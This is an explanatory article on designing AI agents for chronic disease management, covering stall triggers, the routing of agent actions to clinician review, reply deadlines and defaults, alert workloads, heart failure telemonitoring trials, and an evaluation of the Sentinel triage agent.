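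Suppose the physician adds a second drug for the man with a pressure of 149, but the prescription never reaches the pharmacy. It could take weeks to detect the problem from his blood pressure. If the clinic expects patients to collect a new drug within three days, the agent can start looking on day four into why he hasn't. Similarly, if a referral to a kidney specialist never arrives, the patient may seem not to be responding to care she never received.

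Under Dhar and colleagues' rule, even a late insurance claim goes to a person. In chronic care, the agent could first follow up on a late task itself and involve staff only if that fails, since Singh and colleagues classify follow-through as operational work.

A task deadline can't reveal delays in work that nobody has requested. If the physician never decides to add the second drug, no prescription can be overdue. The stall clock keeps running, however, and eventually brings the patient back to the physician's attention.

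### Medicare's improvement targets

Singh and colleagues' thresholds for a first improvement match the targets in ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that started in July 2026 and pays organisations according to their patients' results. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets out the terms that apply until the end of 2027 in its *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*.

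A patient can meet an ACCESS target by reaching control or by making a minimum improvement from baseline. CMS describes the minimum improvement as clinically meaningful but not the patient's ultimate goal. Singh and colleagues list minimum improvements of 15 mmHg in systolic pressure, 1.0 percentage point in HbA1c, 30 mg/dL in LDL cholesterol and 5% in weight. However, CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* uses a 10 mmHg reduction as its example, so a clinic should check which figure applies to its patients before building one into an agent.

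ACCESS allows 12 months for an improvement that Singh and colleagues' stall rule requires within 8 weeks in hypertension. It therefore supports the size of the improvement more than the 8-week deadline, which depends entirely on how quickly the drugs work.

The payment formula gives organisations little reason to go beyond the target. According to Mondaq, ACCESS pays $90 to $420 per patient per year and withholds half until the end of the year. Milliman, an actuarial firm, explains that in the first year an organisation receives the full amount if at least 50% of its patients meet their targets. Below 50%, the payment falls in proportion, but never to less than half of the full amount. For 100 patients at $420 each, leaving out other adjustments, this gives:

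| Patients who meet their targets | Payment for the year |
|---|---|
| 10 | $21,000 |
| 25 | $21,000 |
| 30 | $25,200 |
| 50 | $42,000 |
| 80 | $42,000 |

Between 25 and 50 patients, each additional success brings in $840. Beyond 50, another success brings in nothing, at least until CMS raises the threshold. CMS's *How does the ACCESS payment approach differ from traditional Medicare fee-for-service?* explains that the threshold rises with each year of participation. An organisation that followed these incentives would concentrate on patients close to a target. It would gain nothing that year from further treating a man whose blood pressure has fallen from 178 to 163, because he already counts as a success. It would also benefit from an unusually high baseline reading, which makes any later improvement look larger.

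An agent can end up with the same priorities if its stall trigger relies on the payment target. Once the man reaches 163, the trigger no longer applies, and only the deadline for the intermediate milestone can bring him back to a physician. CMS publishes risk-adjusted results and sets a new target for each care period, which gives organisations some reason to continue, but a care period lasts a year, which is a long time to leave someone at 163. The clinic should therefore use the payment target only to check for early progress, and continue to escalate until the patient reaches the physician's treatment target.

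### What Altitude's simulation tested

Singh and colleagues did not test escalating cases when patients stop improving, even in their own simulation. They predict it will shorten the time to disease control, especially for patients with several diseases, low health literacy or less capable clinicians, and propose testing this in real clinics.

The simulation compared ways for an agent to learn from clinicians' records, using 2,000 synthetic patients in each population. Half had clinicians who were slow to intensify treatment, 30% had quicker clinicians, and 20% had quicker clinicians who also used outreach. The agent either learned equally from all clinicians or gave more weight to those whose patients did better. It received its reward either at each improvement milestone or at the end, based on the patient's final condition. The table shows the share of patients who made a first improvement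 and the share who reached control.

| How the agent learned | Hypertension: first improvement | Hypertension: control | Diabetes: first improvement | Diabetes: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent, simulated clinicians only | 96% | 14% | 91% | 27% |
| Equal weights, milestone reward | 85% | 14% | 72% | 16% |
| More weight to better clinicians, milestone reward | 89% | 12% | 74% | 17% |
| More weight to better clinicians, final reward | 97% | 18% | 92% | 42% |

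The choice of reward seems to have mattered more than the weighting, which Singh and colleagues credit for their best result. With the milestone reward, the weighting raised diabetes control only from 16% to 17%, and hypertension control fell from 14% to 12%, well within the variation between runs. The large gain came when they also switched to the final reward. They didn't test the final reward with equal weights, so it is unknown how much the weighting contributed.

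The weak results with the milestone reward matter here because the same milestones define a stall. Singh and colleagues think this reward gave the agent too much credit for partial improvement and too little reason to pursue full control, which would support the concern about treating to the payment target. But an agent that pursued partial improvements should have achieved more of them, and this one achieved fewer, 74% against 92% in diabetes. Singh and colleagues also mention that the agent had a very coarse description of each patient, which may have caused some of the difference.

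Singh and colleagues report that the agent in their simulation learned poor policies unless it was given each patient's improvement since baseline, because it couldn't otherwise distinguish a treatment that worked from one that didn't. This supports tracking progress, but the simulation can't show whether a physician would act when a patient stopped improving. The physicians who judged their patients' high home blood pressures acceptable give some reason to doubt that they would.

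### When the treatment should stay the same

Continuing the same treatment can be right for a patient who has stopped improving, although Singh and colleagues write that it is by definition wrong. An 86-year-old woman who has fallen twice may be safer with a systolic pressure of 148 than with a drug that could make her dizzy. *Time to Treatment Intensification to Reduce Diabetes-Related Complications* warns that a strict HbA1c target increases the risk of low blood sugar, which can be fatal. Other patients have discussed adding a drug with their physician and refused it.

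The agent should therefore measure progress against each patient's own target. Physicians also need a way to record that they have reviewed a stalled case and decided not to change treatment. Otherwise, the agent will keep calling the 86-year-old and sending her physician the same case. The decision should expire, perhaps after six months, because frailty can also become one of the soft reasons that Phillips and colleagues described.

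When a patient can't afford his medication, the treatment can appear to be failing. Suppose the man with a pressure of 149 can afford only one of his two drugs and is embarrassed to say so. His physician thinks he is taking both, sees poor control, and adds a third. If the man is later hospitalized and the nurses give him all three, his blood pressure could fall dangerously low.

Some physicians may already hold back for this reason. *Modelling factors associated with therapeutic inertia in hypertensive patients*, a study of 200 patients in Burkina Faso, found that the odds of treatment staying unchanged were about 15 times as high when patients weren't following it, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 74. The researchers counted this as inertia, but a physician might reasonably want a patient to take the existing drugs before adding more.

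Holding back can also be unfair. Singh and colleagues note that clinicians may treat a patient less aggressively if they expect poor follow-through, and that research on health disparities has documented clinicians doing this unconsciously. An agent trained on such decisions could learn to expect less improvement from poorer patients. A stall deadline avoids this if it is the same for everyone, but a clinic that sets a separate deadline for patients who have historically improved slowly would reintroduce the disparity.

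Once the agent learns that the man isn't taking his tablets because he can't afford them, it should pass his case to someone who can find a cheaper drug or arrange financial help, rather than keep calling him. It should also tell his physician that he has been taking only one of the two drugs, so that she doesn't add a third.

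## Combining the triggers and setting deadlines for a reply

Risk, uncertainty and a lack of improvement can each trigger a referral to a clinician, and these triggers can conflict. A patient who hasn't improved for months needs a quick decision, but if he also has an unusual history, the agent shouldn't make it. The clinic therefore needs a single procedure that determines who decides on each proposed action and how soon.

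### Three outcomes

Singh and colleagues route every proposed action to one of three outcomes.

| Outcome | Conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous execution | The action is operational and below the risk limit, the agent's confidence is high, the patient resembles past patients, and the rules on consent and contact allow it | Scheduling a follow-up visit, calling about a missed appointment |
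| Clinician review with a default | The action is clinical and at or near the risk limit, or the agent's confidence is moderate | A standard intensification that guidelines support |
| Clinician decision required | The action crosses the risk limit, confidence is low, the patient is unusual, or the action belongs to a category that always needs human judgement | Starting a new drug, acting against a patient's stated preference |

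The agent can take an action alone only if the action meets every condition in the first row. With a default, the action proceeds if the clinician doesn't respond within a set time. If an action meets any condition in the third row, the agent can't take it until a clinician has reviewed the case and made a decision.

Read literally, the table has no row for a clinical action that is well below the risk limit and proposed with high confidence for a typical patient. Singh and colleagues probably want such actions in the second row, since they put standard intensifications there.

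Singh and colleagues expect that some clinical actions will run autonomously, in a share that starts low and grows with the agent's track record. This also conflicts with the first row, which admits only operational actions and so keeps that share at zero. A clinic would have to rewrite the row to allow any clinical action, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't formally worked out when a decision can safely move into it.

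### The rule as pseudocode

The version below checks the hard limits first and sends the leftover clinical actions to review with a default.

```
for each proposed action:
    if it would break a rule on consent, frequency or hours:
        hold it, and alert staff if it can't wait
    else if it crosses a risk limit
         or its category always needs a clinician
         or the patient is unusual
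         or confidence is low:
        require a clinician's decision
    else if it is operational and confidence is high:
        run it
    else:
        send it for review, with a default and a deadline

for each patient who has stalled:
    if no treatment decision is waiting for a clinician:
        request one

sort the review queue by:
    1. urgency
    2. time since the stall began, longest first
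```

The second block is necessary because the first routes only actions that the agent proposes. If the agent never proposes a dose increase, the first block has no increase to route, no matter how long the patient has been above target.

A stall changes a case's place in the queue but not its outcome. Singh and colleagues specify only that a long stall raises priority. The pseudocode ranks urgency above the length of the stall, because a dangerous potassium result from this morning must be reviewed before a blood pressure that has been high since spring.

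### Three proposals

A 55-year-old man misses his blood pressure visit on Tuesday, and the agent proposes to call him at ten on Wednesday morning. He has agreed to calls, and the clinic has contacted him only once this week. The call is operational and the agent is confident, so the call goes ahead. If he mentions chest pain on the phone, the agent has to treat that as a new and urgent case, because the rule covers only a call about the appointment.

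The agent's next proposal is to raise lisinopril from 10 to 20 mg for the 61-year-old woman whose home systolic pressure averages 146. Guidelines support the increase, and her recent potassium and kidney results are normal. The action is clinical, so the proposal goes to her physician with a default and a deadline of three working days. She passed the eight-week stall deadline five weeks ago, so she is ahead of non-urgent patients who stalled more recently.

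The third patient is a 47-year-old man with diabetes and a transplanted kidney. The agent proposes an SGLT2 inhibitor with 96% confidence, but the drug is new to him and his history is unusual, and either fact alone would require a clinician's decision. His case goes near the top of the queue because his HbA1c has not improved for ten weeks, but the prescription still cannot go out until a clinician approves it, however long that takes.

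Singh and colleagues set a response window only for reviews with a default, but required decisions need a deadline too, because the patient is at risk if his physician never replies. If the deadline passes without a reply, the clinic should find another clinician, and the prescription should stay on hold.

### When nobody replies

If the woman's physician doesn't reply within three working days, the default sends the 20 mg order to the pharmacy without any clinician's authorisation.

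The argument for such a default is that waiting also does harm, and that clinicians often fail to act on things they would support. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this kind of default at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. An algorithm identified patients with advanced cancer who might benefit from palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms. In the intervention clinics, the oncologist received a message and had 48 hours to opt out and give a reason. Otherwise, a nurse phoned the patient to offer a visit. Oncologists let the offer go ahead for 265 of 296 patients (89.5%), and 43.9% of patients completed a visit, compared with 8.3% under usual care.

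But in this trial, a physician's silence led only to a phone call. Research staff had already checked each patient's chart, and the patient could still say no, as did 37% of the patients who were not opted out. No second clinician checks a dose increase that goes ahead because the physician did not reply. The patient could refuse the new tablets, but she may assume that her physician chose them.

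Defaults can strongly influence what clinicians order. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, describes a hospital study that changed a default to encourage platelet counts after transfusions. The share of patients with an order rose from 7% to 59.4%, then fell to 7.5% when the researchers reversed the change. Clinicians may also follow a default that is wrong for the patient.

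The main argument against a default is that a physician who doesn't reply may agree, may have a reason to leave the treatment alone, or may not have opened the message. Lee, Anastos-Wallen and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements*, examined 552 alerts about high home readings at a family practice in Philadelphia. The alerts carried no default, and clinicians had no instructions on how to respond. They acted on 343 alerts, after an average of 3.2 days. For another 130, nearly a quarter, the record contained no response.

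Two physicians reviewed the records to find out why treatment hadn't changed. Of the 196 unchanged cases without a documented reason, they could infer a reason for 106, such as falling readings or a recent drug change that needed more time. Clinicians had at least acknowledged 66 of the 196 alerts, leaving 130 unanswered. Even if all 66 were among the explained cases, there was a plausible clinical reason to leave treatment unchanged for at least 40 of the unanswered alerts. If every alert had triggered a dose increase by default when no one replied, at least 40 increases would have gone ahead that a physician had grounds to refuse. Clinicians might have replied more often if they had known that not replying would change a dose, but the study can't show this. Lee and colleagues also couldn't verify that anyone had read the alerts.

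Unread proposals weaken review even when the reviewers are good. A physician who catches 70% of the errors in the proposals she reads will catch about 53% of all errors if a quarter of the proposals go through unread (0.70 × 0.75), and 7% if 90% do.

There is little direct evidence on autonomous AI prescribing. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, found one published prospective trial, in which an algorithm prescribed a drug to prevent a complication of stem cell transplants, subject to a physician's veto. The trial's investigators call it a proof of concept in *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* and want tests in other settings. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, an editorial on pharmacy governance, argues that current evidence doesn't justify autonomous prescribing.

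Clinicians are also reluctant to let AI prescribe without their sign-off. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US prescribers, mostly from one university hospital system. About 24% supported letting AI refill low-risk drugs without a clinician's sign-off for patients without complex conditions, and at most 5% supported it for new prescriptions. The survey didn't cover dose increases. It asked who was responsible when a patient had a serious drug reaction, but only for cases where the AI hadn't escalated or the clinician had agreed with it. It didn't ask who would be responsible if the clinician received the case but didn't reply, which is when a default would take effect.

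A clinic can test a proposed default for unanswered messages by asking whether it would let the agent take the action without sending any message. If so, a physician should approve written limits in advance, and the reply window gives her an extra chance to object. If not, the agent shouldn't act without a reply. Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending an agent's actions when the conditions that support them fail. By the same reasoning, the default should switch to holding the action whenever the physician is on leave or the queue will take longer to clear than the deadline allows.

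### What to do at the deadline

Proceeding is only one of four things a clinic can do when the deadline passes.

| At the deadline | Main weakness | Needed at night and at weekends |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed with the default | An error may reach the patient unread | A clock that stops when no reviewer is on duty, and someone the patient can call about side effects |
| Hold the current treatment | The patient stays above target, or runs out of tablets if the proposal was a renewal | A way to pull urgent cases out of the hold |
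| Reassign to another clinician | The new clinician may not know the patient and may be just as busy | A named person on duty with access to the record and authority to decide |
| Send to the on-call clinician | Routine cases interrupt someone who is there for emergencies | A staffed rota, a working phone number for the patient, and instructions for when to call an ambulance |

For the woman on lisinopril, reassigning the request is better than proceeding without a reply. She has already waited thirteen weeks, so the clinic gains almost nothing by saving another three working days. Keeping her on her current dose in the meantime is safe enough, provided the case moves to somebody new. If the proposal were a renewal and she had two tablets left, waiting would interrupt her treatment, so the clinic should send the request to whoever is on duty that day.

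With insulin, there is more reason to act quickly, but a mistake that no clinician has read is also more dangerous. Pre-authorised limits suit routine insulin changes better than a reply window, and anything outside the limits should go to a clinician who is actually available.

Reassigning alerts to a pool of nurses helps only if those nurses have the time and authority to act on them. The Philadelphia study first sent alerts to primary care clinicians, then switched to a nurse pool after those clinicians gave feedback. Varma (2023), in *Highlights from the 2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement*, writes that remote monitoring of implanted heart devices falls largely on allied health staff and is often under-resourced. *Remote Monitoring*, a review of the same field, concludes that monitoring improves important outcomes when the clinic is organised to respond promptly, typically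 with dedicated nurses and technicians supported by doctors.

Deadlines for routine cases should count only working hours. A 48-hour window that opens at 5 p.m. on Friday closes at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before a weekday clinic reopens. Deadlines for urgent cases should run around the clock, with a person available to respond when they expire.

*Real-World Analysis of Organ Transplantation-Specific Agent Based on Large Language Model* found that transplant patients accepted a specialist AI agent as a source of support at night, when staff were unavailable. The study had no objective clinical endpoints, so it can't show that the agent made patients safer. Patients will also report urgent symptoms to an agent that answers at night, so there needs to be a clinician on duty whom it can alert.

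### A week's queue for 1,000 patients

Whether anyone can meet a deadline depends on how much work arrives. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* (Van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues, 2025) covers a year of blood pressure monitoring at a hospital in Rotterdam. The 174 patients were active for an average of 207 days and generated 2,101 actions for the monitoring nurses, with all of a patient's alerts on a given day counted as one action. Of these, 1,626 were administrative and 475 were clinical, such as a phone call or a treatment change.

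Scaling this up to 1,000 patients takes four assumptions:

- The patients generate work at the Rotterdam rate, about 0.41 actions per patient per week.
- An administrative action takes 5 minutes and a clinical one 10. Van Steenkiste and colleagues assumed these times and didn't measure them.
- Raising the alert thresholds by 10 mmHg systolic and 5 mmHg diastolic saves 46% of the nurses' time, as in their scenario analysis.
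- The clinic has 30 hours of reviewer time a week, a figure invented for this example.

| | Higher thresholds | Thresholds 10/5 mmHg lower |
|---|---|---|
| Review work arriving each week | 22.4 hours | 41.7 hours |
| Reviewer time available | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Spare time or shortfall | 7.6 hours spare | 11.7 hours short |
| Backlog after four weeks | None | 47 hours |

In their summary, Van Steenkiste and colleagues report a workload of 6.2 minutes per patient per month, but they appear to have divided the total time by twelve months, when the average patient was active for just under seven. The workload per active month is about 10.9 minutes.

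A clinic that had a quarter of its reviewer time free therefore falls further behind every week after it lowers its thresholds by 10/5 mmHg to catch more patients. After four weeks, a new case waits about eight working days. The long-stalled patients at the front of the queue may still get a prompt answer, but everyone behind them waits longer.

Applying a default to every case that gets no reply by its deadline would hide this overload. Once waits reach the deadline, the backlog stops growing and the clinic appears to be coping. But the reviewers still have time for only 30 of the 41.7 hours of work, so 28% of it goes through unread. A clinic that uses defaults should therefore track how many proposals expire unopened, because the length of the queue won't show the problem.

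Review work peaks on Mondays if weekend alerts wait until then, as they did for the Rotterdam nurses, who worked office hours. Even with the higher thresholds, three days' work could require up to 9.6 hours of review on a Monday, when the clinic has six hours of reviewer time. Combining each patient's weekend alerts into one action, as the nurses did, reduces the peak.

Operational actions that need review join the same queue. Suppose the 1,000 patients need 600 routine bookings and outreach contacts a week, and each review takes two minutes. If 70% run without review, as Singh and colleagues estimate for mature operations, reviewing the other 180 takes six hours, which just fits into the spare time at the higher thresholds. If only half run without review, the remaining 300 take ten hours and the clinic falls behind. The 70% estimate is untested, and participants in *The Doctor Will (Still)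 See You Now* described tight constraints on autonomy even for administrative tasks and documentation, so a new clinic shouldn't hire assuming it will reach 70%.

### What a good handover contains

A reviewer with five minutes needs an alert that makes the case clear quickly. Kim and colleagues contrast an alert reporting a 50 mmHg swing in systolic pressure within 24 hours with one that reads "BP > 140". The first is useful even to a clinician who disagrees about its urgency. The second adds no new information if the patient's pressure has been high for years, and it erodes trust.

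The alerts in the Philadelphia study listed five to ten recent readings, including normal ones, but they left out office readings, upcoming appointments and recent treatment changes, which were often the reason to do nothing. A good handover contains:

- the decision needed, the deadline, and what happens if nobody replies
- the trigger that sent the case to a clinician
- the trend in home and office readings, with dates
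- current drugs and doses, the last change, and the effect it should have had by now
- whether the patient is taking the drugs, and what the agent has already tried
- relevant test results, symptoms, upcoming visits and the patient's stated wishes
- the agent's recommendation or the main options, unless the patient is too unusual for the agent to assess.

The exception in the last item comes from LaRocco and colleagues, who distinguish two reasons for uncertainty. When the evidence supported several treatments without favouring one, 71% of the prescribers wanted to see the competing options, and 15% wanted only the clinical data with no recommendation. When the agent was uncertain because it had seen too few similar patients, 37% wanted the options and 47% wanted only the data. LaRocco and colleagues argue for hiding the recommendation in the second case because a clinician might otherwise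 trust a guess.

The survey measured preferences, not whether either format leads to better decisions. Hiding the recommendation could also backfire. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians withheld needed treatment more often when they saw only a message that the model was deferring. The handover should state plainly that the agent can't assess this patient and that the patient still needs a decision.

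For the woman on lisinopril, the message might read:

> **Decision needed by Thursday, 5 p.m.:** Should lisinopril go up from 10 to 20 mg? If you don't reply, the dose stays the same and the case goes to Dr Osei.
>
> **Why now:** Her home systolic pressure has averaged 146 for 13 weeks, with no downward trend. Her last office reading was 149. Her dose hasn't changed in that time.
>
> **Checked:** Her potassium and kidney function were normal two weeks ago. She collects her tablets on time and reports taking them daily. She has had no dizziness or falls. Her next visit is in six weeks.
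>
> **If you approve,** the agent will book a potassium test for two weeks after the change.
>
> **You can** approve, change the dose, keep the current dose (with a reason), or pass the case to a colleague.

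## Keeping the number of alerts manageable

A clear handover helps only if the reviewer has time to read it. Clinics had this problem before AI agents existed. Of three large trials of home monitoring in heart failure, two found no benefit and one found fewer deaths. Kim and colleagues argue that alerts overwhelmed the staff in the unsuccessful trials, and they designed Sentinel to prevent this. The trials' own papers only partly support that explanation.

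### Three heart failure trials

Patients with heart failure often retain fluid before they become ill enough to need hospital care, so sudden weight gain can be a warning. *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues, 2010) reports the Tele-HF trial of 1,653 patients who had recently been in hospital. Half of them phoned an automated line every day and answered questions about their weight and symptoms on the keypad. Certain answers produced a "variance", which staff at the patient's cardiology practice had to follow up. Within 180 days, 52.3% of the monitored patients had died or returned to hospital, compared with 51.5% of those receiving usual care.

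The BEAT-HF trial used better equipment and added coaching (Ong, Romano and colleagues, 2016, *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients*). Devices sent readings from patients' homes to nurses in a call centre, who phoned the patient whenever a reading crossed a threshold. Among the 1,437 patients, 50.8% of those with monitoring and 49.2% of those without it returned to hospital within 180 days.

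TIM-HF2 went further by making a team of physicians and nurses in Berlin responsible for acting on the data at any hour. Koehler, Koehler and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)*, analysed 1,538 patients. Over about a year, 61 of 765 monitored patients died, compared with 89 of 773 under usual care. The monitored patients' death rate was about 30% lower (hazard ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.96). A sensitivity analysis gave a hazard ratio of 0.74 (0.54 to 1.02), so the evidence for fewer deaths is good but not overwhelming.

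| | Tele-HF | BEAT-HF | TIM-HF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed the data | Staff at 33 cardiology practices, on weekdays | Nurses in a call centre | Physicians and nurses in one centre, day and night |
| Who could change treatment | The patient's cardiologist | The patient's own clinicians, after a call from the nurse or patient | The centre's physicians, as well as the patient's own |
| Volume | 29,163 variances, median 21 per patient | 18,531 of 221,211 readings over a threshold, median 22 per patient | 1,026,078 measurements, median 1,421 per patient |
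| Patients' use of the system | 55% of those who started still called at least three times a week by week 26 | 55% sent data on more than half of the first 30 days | 97% sent at least 70% of their daily data |
| Result | No benefit | No reduction in readmissions | Fewer deaths |

### Did too many alerts cause the failures?

Neither unsuccessful trial measured whether alerts overloaded the staff, but rough calculations suggest that the average load was modest. Tele-HF generated about 880 variances per practice. If patients joined evenly over three years, an average practice handled about six a week, though practices with many participants had several times more. In BEAT-HF, readings over a threshold averaged about 29 per weekday for the whole call centre. Nurses may still have struggled on busy days.

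Kim and colleagues also write that Tele-HF had no specified algorithms connecting signals with responses. The trial had no standard rule for changing treatment, but practices had to contact every patient with a variance and document what they did, and a coordinating centre checked the records every two to three weeks. According to I.M. Matters' *Telemonitoring no more effective than usual care after hospitalization in heart failure* (2010), an editorial published with the trial noted that the paper didn't detail how promptly or appropriately clinicians responded.

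The trial investigators suggest other explanations. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that 14% of the monitored patients never used the system and that many others stopped. Ong and colleagues also mention poor adherence, and add that changes in weight and symptoms may not give adequate warning of a crisis. Kim and colleagues quote this last point but add the words "without clinical context", which aren't in the original. The addition matters for AI agents because an agent that checks the patient's record can fix the problem if weight is misleading only when read in isolation, but better filtering won't help if weight often doesn't change in time.

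TIM-HF2 shows that monitoring can benefit patients even when it produces a lot of data. Its patients sent about four measurements a day, compared with fewer than two in BEAT-HF. But the centre was well staffed. Healio (2018) reports that four physicians and five nurses worked there by day, with one physician on call at the centre overnight and another at home. If the monitored patients were spread evenly over the trial, the centre would have had about 160 at a time, or 18 per daytime staff member. Software also ranked patients by risk, using their daily data and a blood test.

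This result fits the overload explanation, but other explanations fit equally well. Nearly all the patients kept sending data, physicians at the centre could change drugs themselves, and the researchers had selected patients who seemed likely to benefit. *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* reports no reduction in deaths in the first TIM-HF trial, which also had a 24-hour centre, so round-the-clock staffing can't be the whole explanation. The researchers used that trial to choose the patients for TIM-HF2, all of whom had been in hospital for heart failure within the past year and none of whom had major depression.

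An agent that only reduces false alarms would reproduce one part of the TIM-HF2 intervention. The clinic would still need patients who keep taking their measurements and a clinician who can change treatment the same day.

### How many alerts lead to action

Newer programmes report more about what staff do with alerts. *Remote Patient Monitoring and Digital Therapeutics Enhancing the Continuum of Care* describes a 12-week heart failure pilot in which an app raised 1,322 alerts. The nurse needed to open the patient's record for only 41 of them (3%). She phoned 34 patients, of whom 9 needed a drug change and 4 needed emergency or specialist care.

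The share was higher in the Rotterdam blood pressure programme that van Steenkiste and colleagues studied, where about 23% of the nurses' actions were clinical, though only 150 of the 2,101 (7%) included a change of treatment. In *Sane Approach to Optimizing the Workload in Remote Monitoring*, nurses reviewed 1,118 alert transmissions from implanted heart devices and needed a heart rhythm specialist's opinion on 25%.

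These percentages aren't directly comparable, because opening a record, phoning a patient and consulting a specialist are different thresholds for relevance. They also measure what staff did, which may differ from what staff should have done, so an alert that a nurse wrongly dismisses counts as irrelevant. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which 15% of alarms were clinically relevant, but it was done in intensive care, where bedside monitors sound continuously, so it is weak evidence about alerts from a home blood pressure cuff.

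Even irrelevant alerts take time to check. The nurses in the heart failure pilot spent 15 to 30 minutes a day checking the dashboard for 30 patients, before any phone calls. At that rate, 1,000 patients would require 8 to 17 hours of checking a day. If the nurses check on working days, this is 10 to 21 minutes per patient per month. For the Rotterdam programme, van Steenkiste and colleagues report 6.2 minutes per patient per month, or about 11 counting only the months in which patients took part. They calculated both figures from assumed task lengths.

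### How Sentinel rates a reading

Sentinel, which Kim and colleagues described in March 2026, is meant to do the checking that takes up nurses' time. It runs on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 and has 21 tools. Seventeen retrieve parts of the patient's record, one looks up diagnosis codes, and three read and search files. Sentinel uses five of the tools for every reading and the others, such as those for clinical notes and phone call records, only when it needs more context.

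Sentinel assigns each reading one of four levels:

- emergency, which means someone should contact the patient within 60 minutes
- urgent, which requires a response within 24 hours
- monitor, which requires a review within 14 days
- not an issue, which requires no action.

A patient's record can show that a reading is more urgent than it looks. For example, most of the clinicians who rated an 87-year-old woman's weight of 72.05 kg saw no issue. Sentinel found that she had left hospital the day before, usually weighed between 66.75 and 68.8 kg, took a drug to remove fluid, and had a lower oxygen level than usual. It rated the reading urgent, and two physicians who later reviewed the case agreed that it was at least urgent.

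### Comparison with thresholds and clinicians

Kim and colleagues took 500 readings from 340 patients on a single weekday. Three physicians and three nurse practitioners rated them, with three of the six rating each reading. All three reviewers agreed on only 43% of the readings, so the standard for judging Sentinel was uncertain. The table compares Sentinel with two simpler methods on the 467 readings that had a majority rating.

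| | Sentinel | Fixed thresholds | Personal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught, of 104 that needed action | 92 (88.5%) | 102 (98.1%) | 19 (18.3%) |
| Left alone, of 363 that didn't | 311 (85.7%) | 215 (59.2%) | 341 (93.9%) |
| False alarms | 52 | 148 | 22 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 64% | 41% | 46% |

Compared with fixed thresholds, Sentinel raised 96 fewer false alarms but missed 10 more readings that needed action. Whether this is better overall depends on how serious the missed readings were and whether staff could have dealt with all 250 flags the fixed thresholds raised. A clinic with enough staff might reasonably prefer the thresholds. In a busier clinic, alert fatigue could lead nurses to overlook more than 10 of the thresholds' correct flags.

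Kim and colleagues also compared Sentinel with each clinician individually. They judged Sentinel and the clinician against the other two reviewers of each reading, and left out readings on which those two disagreed. The clinicians together recognised 24 of 40 emergencies (60%), while Sentinel recognised 39 (97.5%), though these totals count some readings more than once. One nurse practitioner caught 95% of the readings that needed action, more than Sentinel's 90.9%, but rated a third of readings too severely and recognised only one of eight emergencies.

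This comparison favours Sentinel in some respects. The clinicians worked from prepared summaries and took a median of 7 to 28 seconds per reading, depending on the reviewer, whereas Sentinel searched the record itself and took about 95 seconds. The comparison also left out readings on which the other two reviewers disagreed, which made up between 36% and 46% of each clinician's readings and included many of the difficult cases.

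At the clinicians' median times, one person with prepared summaries could rate 1,000 readings in two to eight hours. Some of Sentinel's value may therefore come from gathering the relevant parts of the record. Software could do that while a nurse makes the judgement, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this combination.

### Checking the apparent false alarms

Sentinel rated 105 readings as more severe than the clinician majority did, and 38 as less severe. To check which ratings were right, Kim and colleagues asked two physicians to reassess the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels above the majority. Working separately, one physician agreed with the original majority on two readings and the other on one. After discussion, they rated 11 readings at Sentinel's level or higher and the other 6 between Sentinel's level and the majority's.

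The physicians saw Sentinel's reasoning as well as the original ratings, so automation bias may have influenced them. Physicians didn't review the other 88 readings that Sentinel had rated too high. Two language models described the patterns in the full set of 105, but one of them was the model Sentinel runs on.

The review also could only improve Sentinel's results, because it covered apparent false alarms but not the 38 readings that Sentinel had rated lower than the clinicians had. Reviewing those might have shown that Sentinel was right about some of them, but it might also have confirmed dangerous misses.

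Sentinel was fairly consistent. In a separate test, it rated 100 readings five times each and gave the same answer every time for 83 of them. Its Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.85. Kappa was lowest for urgent readings, at 0.62, so whether a patient gets a call within a day depends partly on chance.

All six clinicians who rated the readings co-authored the study, which AnsibleHealth funded. The readings came from one company's patients, and the researchers didn't compare results by age, sex or race. Because the study was retrospective, they couldn't measure whether Sentinel's flags led to faster treatment or fewer hospital stays.

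### False alarms when fewer patients are ill

In the study, 92 of Sentinel's 144 flags were correct (64%), partly because 22% of the readings needed action. If *s* is the sensitivity, *t* the specificity and *p* the share of readings that need action, then

share of flags that are correct = *s* × *p* ÷ (*s* × *p* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *p*))

When *p* is 5%, 50 of every 1,000 readings need action. At the accuracy in the study, Sentinel catches about 44 of them and raises about 136 false alarms, so about a quarter of its roughly 180 flags are correct. The table compares this with the fixed thresholds.

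| Readings that need action | Sentinel: flags per 1,000 | Correct | Missed | Fixed thresholds: flags per 1,000 | Correct | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22%, as in the study | 308 | 64% | 26 | 535 | 41% | 4 |
| 10% | 217 | 41% | 12 | 465 | 21% | 2 |
| 5% | 180 | 25% | 6 | 436 | 11% | 1 |

From the first row to the last, the readings that need action fall by more than three quarters, but Sentinel's flags fall by only about 40%. The same will happen over time in a programme that treats its patients well. Fewer of their readings will need action, so a smaller share of its alerts will be correct.

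Reviewing 180 flags at five minutes each takes 15 hours. Kim and colleagues estimate that Sentinel would cost about $124,000 a year for 1,000 readings a day, but this covers only the use of the language model, not the clinicians who respond. If 5% of readings need action, Sentinel's specificity would have to rise from 85.7% to about 95%, with no loss of sensitivity, for half its flags to be correct.

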